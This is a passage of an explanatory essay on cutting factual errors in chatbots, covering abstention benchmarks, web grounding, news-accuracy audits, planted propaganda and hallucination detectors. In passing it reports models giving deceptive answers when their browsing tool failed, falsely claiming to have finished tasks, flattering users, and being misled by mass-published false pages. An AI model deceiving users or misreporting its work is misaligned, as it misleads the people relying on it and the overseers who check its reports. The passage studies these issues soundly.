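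AbstentionBench (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models abstain from questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or fundamentally unanswerable. If the tenant asks "How long do I have to appeal?" without saying where she lives, her question is underspecified because the deadline depends on the state. The model should ask which state she is in. Even a model that knows the deadline in all fifty states could harm her by assuming the wrong state.

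OpenAI reports that o3 declined to answer 44% of the questions it should have declined on this benchmark, and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%. This measure, called recall, does not count needless refusals, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason tended to make them worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and science. Developers often train reasoning on problems that all have a checkable solution, so a model learns to keep going until it has an answer to submit. Reasoning models can still improve at abstaining, as gpt-5-thinking did compared with o3. But its developer had to train for abstention deliberately, and the model still failed to abstain in nearly half the cases where it should have.

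### A balance that moves with each release

AA-Omniscience tests models on closed-book questions, which they must answer from training alone, without search or documents. Kalai and colleagues would mostly approve of how it scores abstention. Artificial Analysis (2025), the benchmarking firm that runs it, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. A model therefore maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

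*AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions when it launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis reported that only three models scored above zero on its scale from −100 to 100, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the newer version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the improvement, since models score almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

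This is good evidence against the idea that errors cannot go any lower. But companies achieved the improvement in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct. This rate and its net score imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on only 5%.

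Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice when the penalty for an error is more than roughly half the credit for a right answer. If a right answer adds 1 point and an error subtracts 9, Carbon scores about 18 points per 100 questions and Fable scores about −130.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first on both accuracy and net score but 15th on avoiding hallucinations. The same pattern explains this result, since the model answered the most questions correctly but usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family as Carbon, is at the cautious extreme, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

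How often a model abstains can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards, reports results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, which was slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

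The net score barely changed, so users got about one additional wrong answer for each additional right one. If the two models know about the same amount, Mythos 5.1 was right on roughly half of the extra questions it attempted. The change clearly hurts someone asking about drug doses or court deadlines, though it probably helps someone trying to recall the name of a film. Anthropic doesn't describe the shift as deliberate, but it measured the change beforehand and still released the model.

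Training a model to admit ignorance does not stop it from stating things it recognises as false. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to make such statements, for example that the moon landing was faked, when an operator's instructions called for them and it judged the harm to be low. However, it was less likely than earlier models to misstate the contents of a file or falsely claim to have finished a task.

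Tests that penalise errors are beginning to influence the rankings that companies advertise, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model ranks first in an overall index of nine tests, including AA-Omniscience. The influence is still limited, because a developer could gain more in the index by improving its model at coding or office work than by teaching it to say "I don't know". Even on AA-Omniscience, the best strategy is to answer when the chance of being wrong is 49%.

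### Whether users would rather have a guess

The commercial objection to abstention is that people don't like it. A chatbot that declined half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would look useless next to a rival that always answered. The automated judges used in training give higher scores to confident wording, which lends the objection some support.

For many questions, users would be right to prefer a guess to "I don't know". Someone trying to remember a film will recognise the title when they see it, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a second or two and the model should guess freely. Users' preference is a much worse guide when they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A tenant asking about a time limit would also rather hear "thirty days" than "I don't know", but she would change her mind on learning that the limit was ten.

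A model can also abstain and still give useful information. Kalai and colleagues contrast the overconfident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which claims less and is more likely to be true. A model could tell the tenant that the deadline depends on her state and can be very short, and that the notice itself may state it. That answer has most of the value of a guess and little of the risk, but it would get no credit on a test graded only as right or wrong, because it doesn't give a number of days.

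Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. Setting the penalty is easier for a company building a particular product. A pharmacy can require its chatbot to be 99% confident before answering questions about doses and far less confident for opening hours, provided the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy on each subject.

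User preference matters least when a wrong answer would harm someone else. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant's past may be happy with a confident guess, but a wrong guess harms the applicant.

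## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

An answer of "I don't know" avoids misleading the tenant about the appeal deadline, but she still needs the deadline. A grounded system searches for it on the web or in a chosen collection of documents, and the model bases its answer on the results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Grounding can supply facts that didn't exist when the developer trained the model, which neither calibration nor abstention can do. If the tenant's state has just changed the limit, an older model may be confidently wrong, while the court's website has the right number. A developer could also retrain the model, but would have to do so every time a fact changed.

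### Where errors enter

The system first turns the question into a search query. If the tenant doesn't name her state, the query may be "eviction appeal deadline", and the results will mostly describe whichever states people write about most. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar mistake. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

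Next, a search engine compares the query with an index of pages and returns those with similar words or meaning. The right page may be missing from the index, or the model may be unable to open it. A model that finds nothing useful should report that, but some answer anyway. When OpenAI made the browsing tool return errors, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive answers 9.1% of the time, only slightly below GPT-5.1's 9.4%.

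The system then ranks the results and passes only the top few to the model, since reading them all would be slow and expensive. The ranking may place an old housing blog above the court's own page. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that an early web-browsing version of GPT-3 made fewer false statements than GPT-3 alone but sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

A model's answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. If a blog wrongly gives a time limit as thirty days, a faithful answer will repeat the error. The model can also misread a correct page, for instance by confusing the deadline for an appeal with the deadline for paying rent.

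Finally, the model adds citations, which may link to a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tested systems that carry out long web searches. The best one, OpenAI Deep Research, gave invalid attributions or unsupported answers in 23% of tasks, and each of the others did so in at least 50%.

If each of the five steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, about one answer in ten will fail at one or more steps. A good citation lets the tenant check the deadline in a few seconds, but she may also see the link and assume she doesn't need to check.

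### Error rates with search on and off

The cleanest way to measure the benefit of search is to ask one model the same questions with and without it. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 system card, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The table gives claim-level error rates.

| Model and prompts | Search off | Search on | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking, LongFact concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
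| gpt-5-thinking, LongFact objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| gpt-5-thinking, FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| o3, LongFact concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 24% |
| o3, LongFact objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 35% |
| o3, FActScore biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of arbitrary facts, such as dates, that models often get wrong from memory. But gpt-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets of prompts, so search did not make up for a weaker model.

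gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) puts its accuracy with web search at 95.1%. *HalluHard* also notes that about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little left to gain. On everyday questions, which are messier, search cut the share of GPT-5.2 answers with errors by only about half, from 12.0% to 6.1%.

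HalluHard is a much harder test. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates the user's two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A grader then opens the sources and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source is missing or misdescribed, or if the text doesn't support the claim. For programming questions, the grader instead fails the whole answer if it contains an invented package or function.

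| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

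These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a failure, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. This especially hurts the score of a model without search, which has to cite from memory. The citation failures and the difficulty of the questions may explain why GPT-5.2 failed on 35.6% of legal claims here, while OpenAI reports an error rate below 1% on legal and regulatory questions typical of ChatGPT.

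Search helped the models cite real sources more than it helped them cite sources that supported their claims. On the research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's rate of missing or wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's rate of unsupported claims fell much more, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss most of GPT-5.2's remaining failures.

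The grader agreed with human annotators on 97% of judgments about whether a reference was correct and 88% of judgments about whether it supported the claim. The annotators checked only ten answers, all to research questions.

The legal results are the most discouraging for the tenant. GPT-5.2's two-point rise with search could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues' 2025 Stanford study of the leading AI tools for legal research. Many require applying a rule to invented facts. In one, a mechanic accused of assault wants a witness to testify that the mechanic had planned to be 1,000 miles away. Search can find the rule of evidence, but the model still has to apply it. A filing deadline is easier to look up, so grounding should help the tenant more than these results suggest.

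OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on hard medical, legal and financial prompts. The comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better use of search.

### Grounded answers about the news

Grounding is well suited to news because many news stories are newer than any model's training data. In an early test, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) asked three chatbots 100 questions about the UK general election in the two weeks before the vote. ChatGPT-4o answered 78% correctly, and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered 83% correctly. Google's Gemini often declined to answer.

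The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a far larger test in 2025, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

A study of AI assistants' answers about news found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy issues in 20%, with some answers having both. The sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. A companion guide by the BBC and EBU also lists invented links and false claims about whether a source was available.

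The 20% figure is the most relevant to factual harm. The 45% figure includes poor attribution, which matters a great deal to broadcasters whose work the chatbots use but less to someone who only needs the fact. Gemini also raises the 45% average. EBU (2025) reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

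The EBU found some improvement on an earlier BBC study, and Full Fact's ten-week test in 2026 was more encouraging. Full Fact's staff marked chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish a general error rate, but failures such as giving an old rule or a rule from somewhere else are the kind that would hurt the tenant.

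### How far a published correction reaches

If chatbots from several companies search the web, one published correction could fix all their answers without the companies doing anything. Full Fact tested this in a separate trial that began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing an article about a false claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. Full Fact put the question to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, then asked again after the article appeared.

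In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before its articles came out and six after. A single error can involve several models, and the 33 earlier ones comprise 60 wrong answers. Grok gave 23 of these, ChatGPT nine and the three Gemini models a combined 28. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so these counts can't be converted into error rates.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair window, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of the window as real. Grok and ChatGPT also mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. Other errors involved only text. For example, Grok wrongly said that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

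Once the articles were online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a corrected answer. The models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration also gave corrected answers. Grok and one of the Gemini models cited Full Fact when they corrected their answers about a fake picture of burning ambulances and a fabricated story about the commentator Katie Hopkins.

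Some errors remained after the article. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still treated a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated and gave the wrong date for a march. Grok still treated a fake protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Before the article, Grok had also attributed a made-up remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Afterward, it dropped the remark but made a new error, incorrectly stating that he was not mayor.

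Six of the original 60 wrong answers therefore appear among the later errors. If Full Fact repeated every question and listed every remaining error, nine in ten of the original errors had disappeared. That is probably the upper limit, since Full Fact says the models gave corrected answers only "in some cases". Some answers would have changed anyway, because models vary from one attempt to the next and other outlets may have debunked the same claims. The answers that cited Full Fact are better evidence that its corrections reached the models.

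Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, though seven of the 60 wrong answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation. Google also said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But it ran that retest after Full Fact got in touch, when fact-checks of the claims were already online. The retest therefore shows that Gemini could find a correction, but not what users would have seen on the first day.

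OpenAI's other objection is stronger. Full Fact's prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures or videos themselves, so ChatGPT may not have had access to some of what it was asked to identify. That could explain why it mistook an image of a political rally for a car boot sale. Still, a model should decline to identify a picture it can't open.

During breaking news, a system has nothing correct to retrieve until a reporter or an official publishes the truth, so the people who ask earliest are the most exposed to errors. Many languages also have few fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Grok drew on Factnameh, the only Persian-language member of an international fact-checking network. During the conflict in the Middle East, Factnameh published 92 reports in the 40 days from 28 February to 8 April 2026, an average of only about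 two a day.

Fact-checkers are unlikely to write about the tenant's deadline, so grounding works for her only if the court keeps its own page up to date and the search finds it.

### Falsehoods planted for models to find

Full Fact's test also shows how a false page can lead to a false answer. Asked whether Prince William had criticised the mayor of London's priorities, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

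Publishing false pages in bulk would easily fool a system that treats many matching pages as a sign of truth, especially on an obscure subject with few accurate pages. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. NewsGuard argues that such articles have infected AI models.

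NewsGuard's monthly audits suggest that live search made chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. The Decoder reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, attributes the rise to models searching the web instead of declining to answer, and sometimes finding pages that propagandists put there.

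The doubling overstates how much worse the chatbots' answers became. The share of responses that were neither false nor refusals also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots attempted, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, well short of double. A similar trade-off appeared in 2021, when GPT-3 with a cautious prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions and *WebGPT* tried to answer nearly all of them. Having sources to quote seems to make models abstain less often.

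NewsGuard's audit can't isolate the effect of search. Euronews (2025) reports false claims in 10% of Claude's answers, 17% of Gemini's, 40% of ChatGPT's and 46% of Perplexity's. Perplexity had repeated none in 2024, when it was already searching the web, so something else must have changed too. The audit also includes leading questions and prompts from users who want to produce propaganda. These are worth testing, but they mean the 35% rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

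A newer test gave much better results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both also used falsehoods that NewsGuard had already identified, and the chatbots may do worse on those that nobody has noticed.

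A company can reduce the risk from unreliable sources by limiting which documents its system may retrieve. A housing charity could restrict its chatbot to court websites and statutes, which propagandists can't easily edit. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this approach. In the study it describes, nearly 99% of the sources that chatbots cited most often were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, yet the chatbots still struggled with fact-checking. The system therefore has to supply the document that settles the question as well as exclude unreliable sites. A small collection also covers fewer subjects, so the charity's chatbot would have nothing to retrieve about an unexpected one.

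### What retrieval costs

Search fees are fairly low per answer. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search charges to check ten long answers containing some 120 claims, or roughly one cent per answer. At that price, a service giving a hundred million answers a day would pay $1.1 million daily. The real cost could be much lower, because a chatbot usually needs far fewer searches to write an answer than a grader needs to check every claim in it, and a company with its own search engine avoids the outside fee.

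The model also has to process what the search finds. Fan and colleagues gave their grader up to about 1,500 words of evidence per claim. If a chatbot retrieved that much for a fifteen-word question, the model would have to process about a hundred times as much text before it began to answer. Each round of searching adds delay, because the system has to process one set of results before it can write a better query. Their grader could search up to five times per claim, which is acceptable in a test but too slow to be pleasant for someone waiting for a reply.

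Companies that want more than the open web also have to pay for licences to sources such as legal databases or newspaper archives. Grounding may be costly for publishers too. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, argues that publishers can't keep producing fact-checked journalism if chatbots don't credit them properly. If she is right, poor citation will eventually leave grounded systems with fewer accurate pages to retrieve.

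## Monitoring answers in live use

A model may still wrongly write "thirty days" even when the court's own page gives the right limit. The company then has one last chance to catch the error before the tenant reads it. A detector has to judge every answer, usually within a second or so, and be right about each one.

A company can also take a random sample of last week's answers and check them slowly to learn how often the model errs. This check comes too late to help the tenant, but it could reveal that answers about housing law got worse after an update.

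Operators can look for errors proactively by checking every answer or only a sample, but the costs are very different. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, estimates that having GPT-4 judge one answer takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents. At that price, a service giving a hundred million answers a day would pay $1 million to $3 million daily to judge them all, but only $100 to $300 to judge a sample of 10,000. Checking every answer therefore requires a much cheaper method.

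### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing tends to change its answer from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this tendency into an error detector. Their system asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "ten days" and "the limit is ten days" do. The system then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

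*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers give the tenant thirty days, *H* is 0. If five say thirty days, three say ten and two say fourteen, *H* is about 1.03, and ten different answers would give 2.30. The system flags a question when *H* passes a chosen threshold. (Another version also uses the model's token probabilities, but it performed about the same.)

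Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers.

Like other checks based on uncertainty, this one misses errors that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary errors, which they call "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist. The system can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it flagged a correct answer because some attempts gave a full date and others only the year.

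Generating ten extra answers to every question would make a chatbot far more expensive to run, and checking long answers takes even more work. To check biographies, the system split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. A paragraph with seven claims would need at least 21 more answers.

### Reading the model's activations

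A detector can use less computation by reusing calculations the model has already done. As a model writes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that takes these numbers and estimates the chance that the token belongs to a false statement. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

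Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had open models write thousands of long answers and Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label each detail as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels from the models' activations. They score each token as the model writes it, so they can flag a suspect detail mid-sentence.

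They also built a stronger version that adds a small set of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, to the model itself. The table shows the percentage of false details that each detector caught for Llama-3.3-70B when its threshold let it wrongly flag 10% of the true ones.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
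| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

The medical row is encouraging because the probes did as well on HealthBench, which they weren't trained on, as on LongFact. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that a detector trained on examples would do worse on unfamiliar questions, and the simple detector they tested did. But labelling errors limit how much anyone can conclude from either figure. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

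A probe that detects invented details can also miss an error that combines real ones. For example, the model might tell a tenant the true deadline for paying overdue rent but call it the deadline for an appeal. Both deadlines exist, but the model has confused them. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider their probes too unreliable for production. When they made the model stop and decline once a token's score passed a threshold, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

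*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to detectors of this kind. It compared 22 detection methods across six sets of questions. Four of the sets put the text of the answers in the prompt, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in wording. On one of these four, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without any information from inside the model. On HaluBench, where the answer is not in the prompt, two trained probes still reached 0.91, while the methods that learned without labelled examples did little better than guessing.

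All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on only about 100 held-out RAGTruth answers, too few to rule out a slight ability to detect errors, but a slight ability would be of little use. Obeso and colleagues' probes were not among the 22, and they don't target contradictions of a source either. Answers based on supplied documents now include much of what chatbots tell people about current facts, and they seem to need a different check.

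Probing also requires access to a model's activations, which a shop usually doesn't have if its chatbot runs on another firm's model. The shop could run an open model over the finished text and probe the open model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one open model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they scored another's answers. But running a second large model uses up much of the computation that probing saves.

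### Comparing an answer with its sources

If the system has retrieved a document, a detector can check whether the answer agrees with it. HaluGate, which vLLM announced in December 2025, does this with three small models that run on ordinary processors.

In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A database returns the correct dates, 1887–1889, and a height of 330 metres, but the language model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate's first model checks whether the question calls for facts, so that the system skips requests such as writing a poem. This model was right 96.4% of the time on vLLM's validation data. The second model reads the database result, the question and the answer, and marks "1950" and "500 meters" as unsupported. The third compares each marked phrase with the source and classifies it as contradicted, unsupported or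 supported. If the phrase is supported, HaluGate removes the mark.

When HaluGate finds a problem, the operator can set it to attach a warning that only the operator's software reads, insert a warning into the answer, block the answer, or just log the problem.

According to vLLM, all this adds 76 milliseconds in a typical case and 162 in a slow one. These totals are the sums of the delays for each component. They also depend on the length of the source, since the second model alone takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens of documents and 365 on 16,000. These delays are still short compared with the five to thirty seconds that vLLM gives as the usual time to generate an answer. Blocking can make users wait much longer. Many chatbots display their words as they write them, but HaluGate needs the finished answer, so a service that might block it has to hold back the whole answer until it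 is complete.

vLLM reports that the second model misses nearly half of the unsupported phrases and that a third of its alarms are false. The third model removes some of the false alarms, but it examines only phrases that the second has marked, so it can't catch the errors that the second missed. vLLM doesn't report the accuracy of the full system.

HaluGate also can't check whether the source is right, so it would pass an answer of "thirty days" copied from an outdated blog. If there is no source, it can only label the answer unverified.

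### Why most alarms are false

A detector can catch most errors and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 5% of them are false, close to the 4.5% that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking. If a detector catches 80% of the 50 false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 true ones, it flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones. Only 40 of those 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

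In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the share of false claims the detector catches and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is:

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector gets worse by this measure as the model gets better:

| Claims that are false | False claims flagged, per 1,000 claims | True claims flagged, per 1,000 claims | Alarms that are right |
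| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If 5% of claims are false, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of true claims for 90% of its alarms to be right. The LoRA probe in the earlier table wrongly flagged 10% of true claims and still caught fewer than 80% of the false details in long answers. HaluGate's second model did better in vLLM's test, where two thirds of its alarms were right, but that share would fall in a service where unsupported phrases are rarer.

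If false alarms occur at random, an answer containing seven true claims has a 52% chance of triggering at least one, so blocking whole answers would make the company withhold about half of its fully correct ones. Deleting only the flagged claims would cut the share of false claims from 5% to 1.2%, but it would also remove 95 true claims for every 40 false ones. That is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good, which is plausible for drug doses and court deadlines but not for film trivia. The deletions may also leave many gaps in the answer.

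A warning leaves true claims in the answer, and it is informative because a flagged claim is about 25 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one. But people who check flagged claims and find that seven in ten are true may stop checking. They may also assume that unflagged claims have been verified, although the detector missed 10 of the 50 errors.

Such a detector is probably better used to decide which claims get a second, slower check. In the example, a slower system with web access would examine only 135 claims instead of 1,000. If it also caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 42 claims would remain flagged, of which 77% would be false. But the two checks together would catch only 32 of the 50 errors. They may also make the same mistakes, since a web search can return the same outdated pages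 from which the model learned the wrong deadline.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a version in which the model does the second check itself. Probes flag doubtful claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. In a separate conversation, the model then decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim. Prasad and colleagues trained it to do this, using other probes to score its attempts. At its best setting, the system wrote 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and kept the one the probes scored highest.

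Hallucinations fell by 58%. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 percentage points of this, and the model's improved behavior after training for 10. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the text more accurate. Scoring a correction with probes was about 90 times cheaper than having a large model check it by web search, though writing 32 corrections cancels some of that saving. Because the model corrects itself from memory, it may well fail to correct a deadline that it learned wrongly.

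Having the model reconsider its claim also avoids an assumption common in research on probes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that researchers often, with little evidence, treat the internal signals a probe reads as the cause of the hallucination and propose to fix errors by altering those signals. A signal could reliably accompany an error without causing it.

### Measuring errors after release

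A detector too unreliable to judge single answers can still measure an average, provided the company knows how often the detector is wrong. If it flags a share *m* of all claims, the true share of false claims is:

*b* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, *m* is 13.5%, and the formula gives the correct 5%. But the estimate depends heavily on *f*. If the detector really flags 11% of true claims while the company assumes 10%, the formula gives 6.4%. The company therefore needs a careful grader to check a random sample of claims now and then, including unflagged ones, because reviewing only flagged claims would not reveal the errors the detector missed.

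Before the full release of GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy in live use. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI gave gpt-5-main to some users in A/B tests, which compare models across different groups of people. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. An offline test on prepared conversations had shown a similar fall of 64%.

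Live and offline results can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that model's August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with real users. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate the difference.

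The cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no comparable figure for factual errors in live use. In the August card, OpenAI says that it designed its factuality tests to be difficult and that the results don't reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT.

The nearest equivalent is the rate of "fabricated facts", which OpenAI forecasts before a release and can compare with live conversations afterwards. That category covers only falsehoods that are evident from the model's reasoning. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the model it uses to detect fabrication has lower precision, meaning that more of its alarms are false. False alarms are hard to avoid when fabrication is rare. OpenAI found it in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, and at that rate about 98% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be false.

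Factual errors are harder to measure than flattery, because a grader can recognise flattery from the conversation alone but has to look up facts such as an appeal deadline. Still, OpenAI already has a grader with web access, and checking a sample of 10,000 conversations would cost little by its standards. It has spent far more on other risks. For example, it monitors all of Astra's work for misaligned behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI may also measure live accuracy without publishing it, because the system that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question learns partly from "measured correctness", according to the GPT-5 card.

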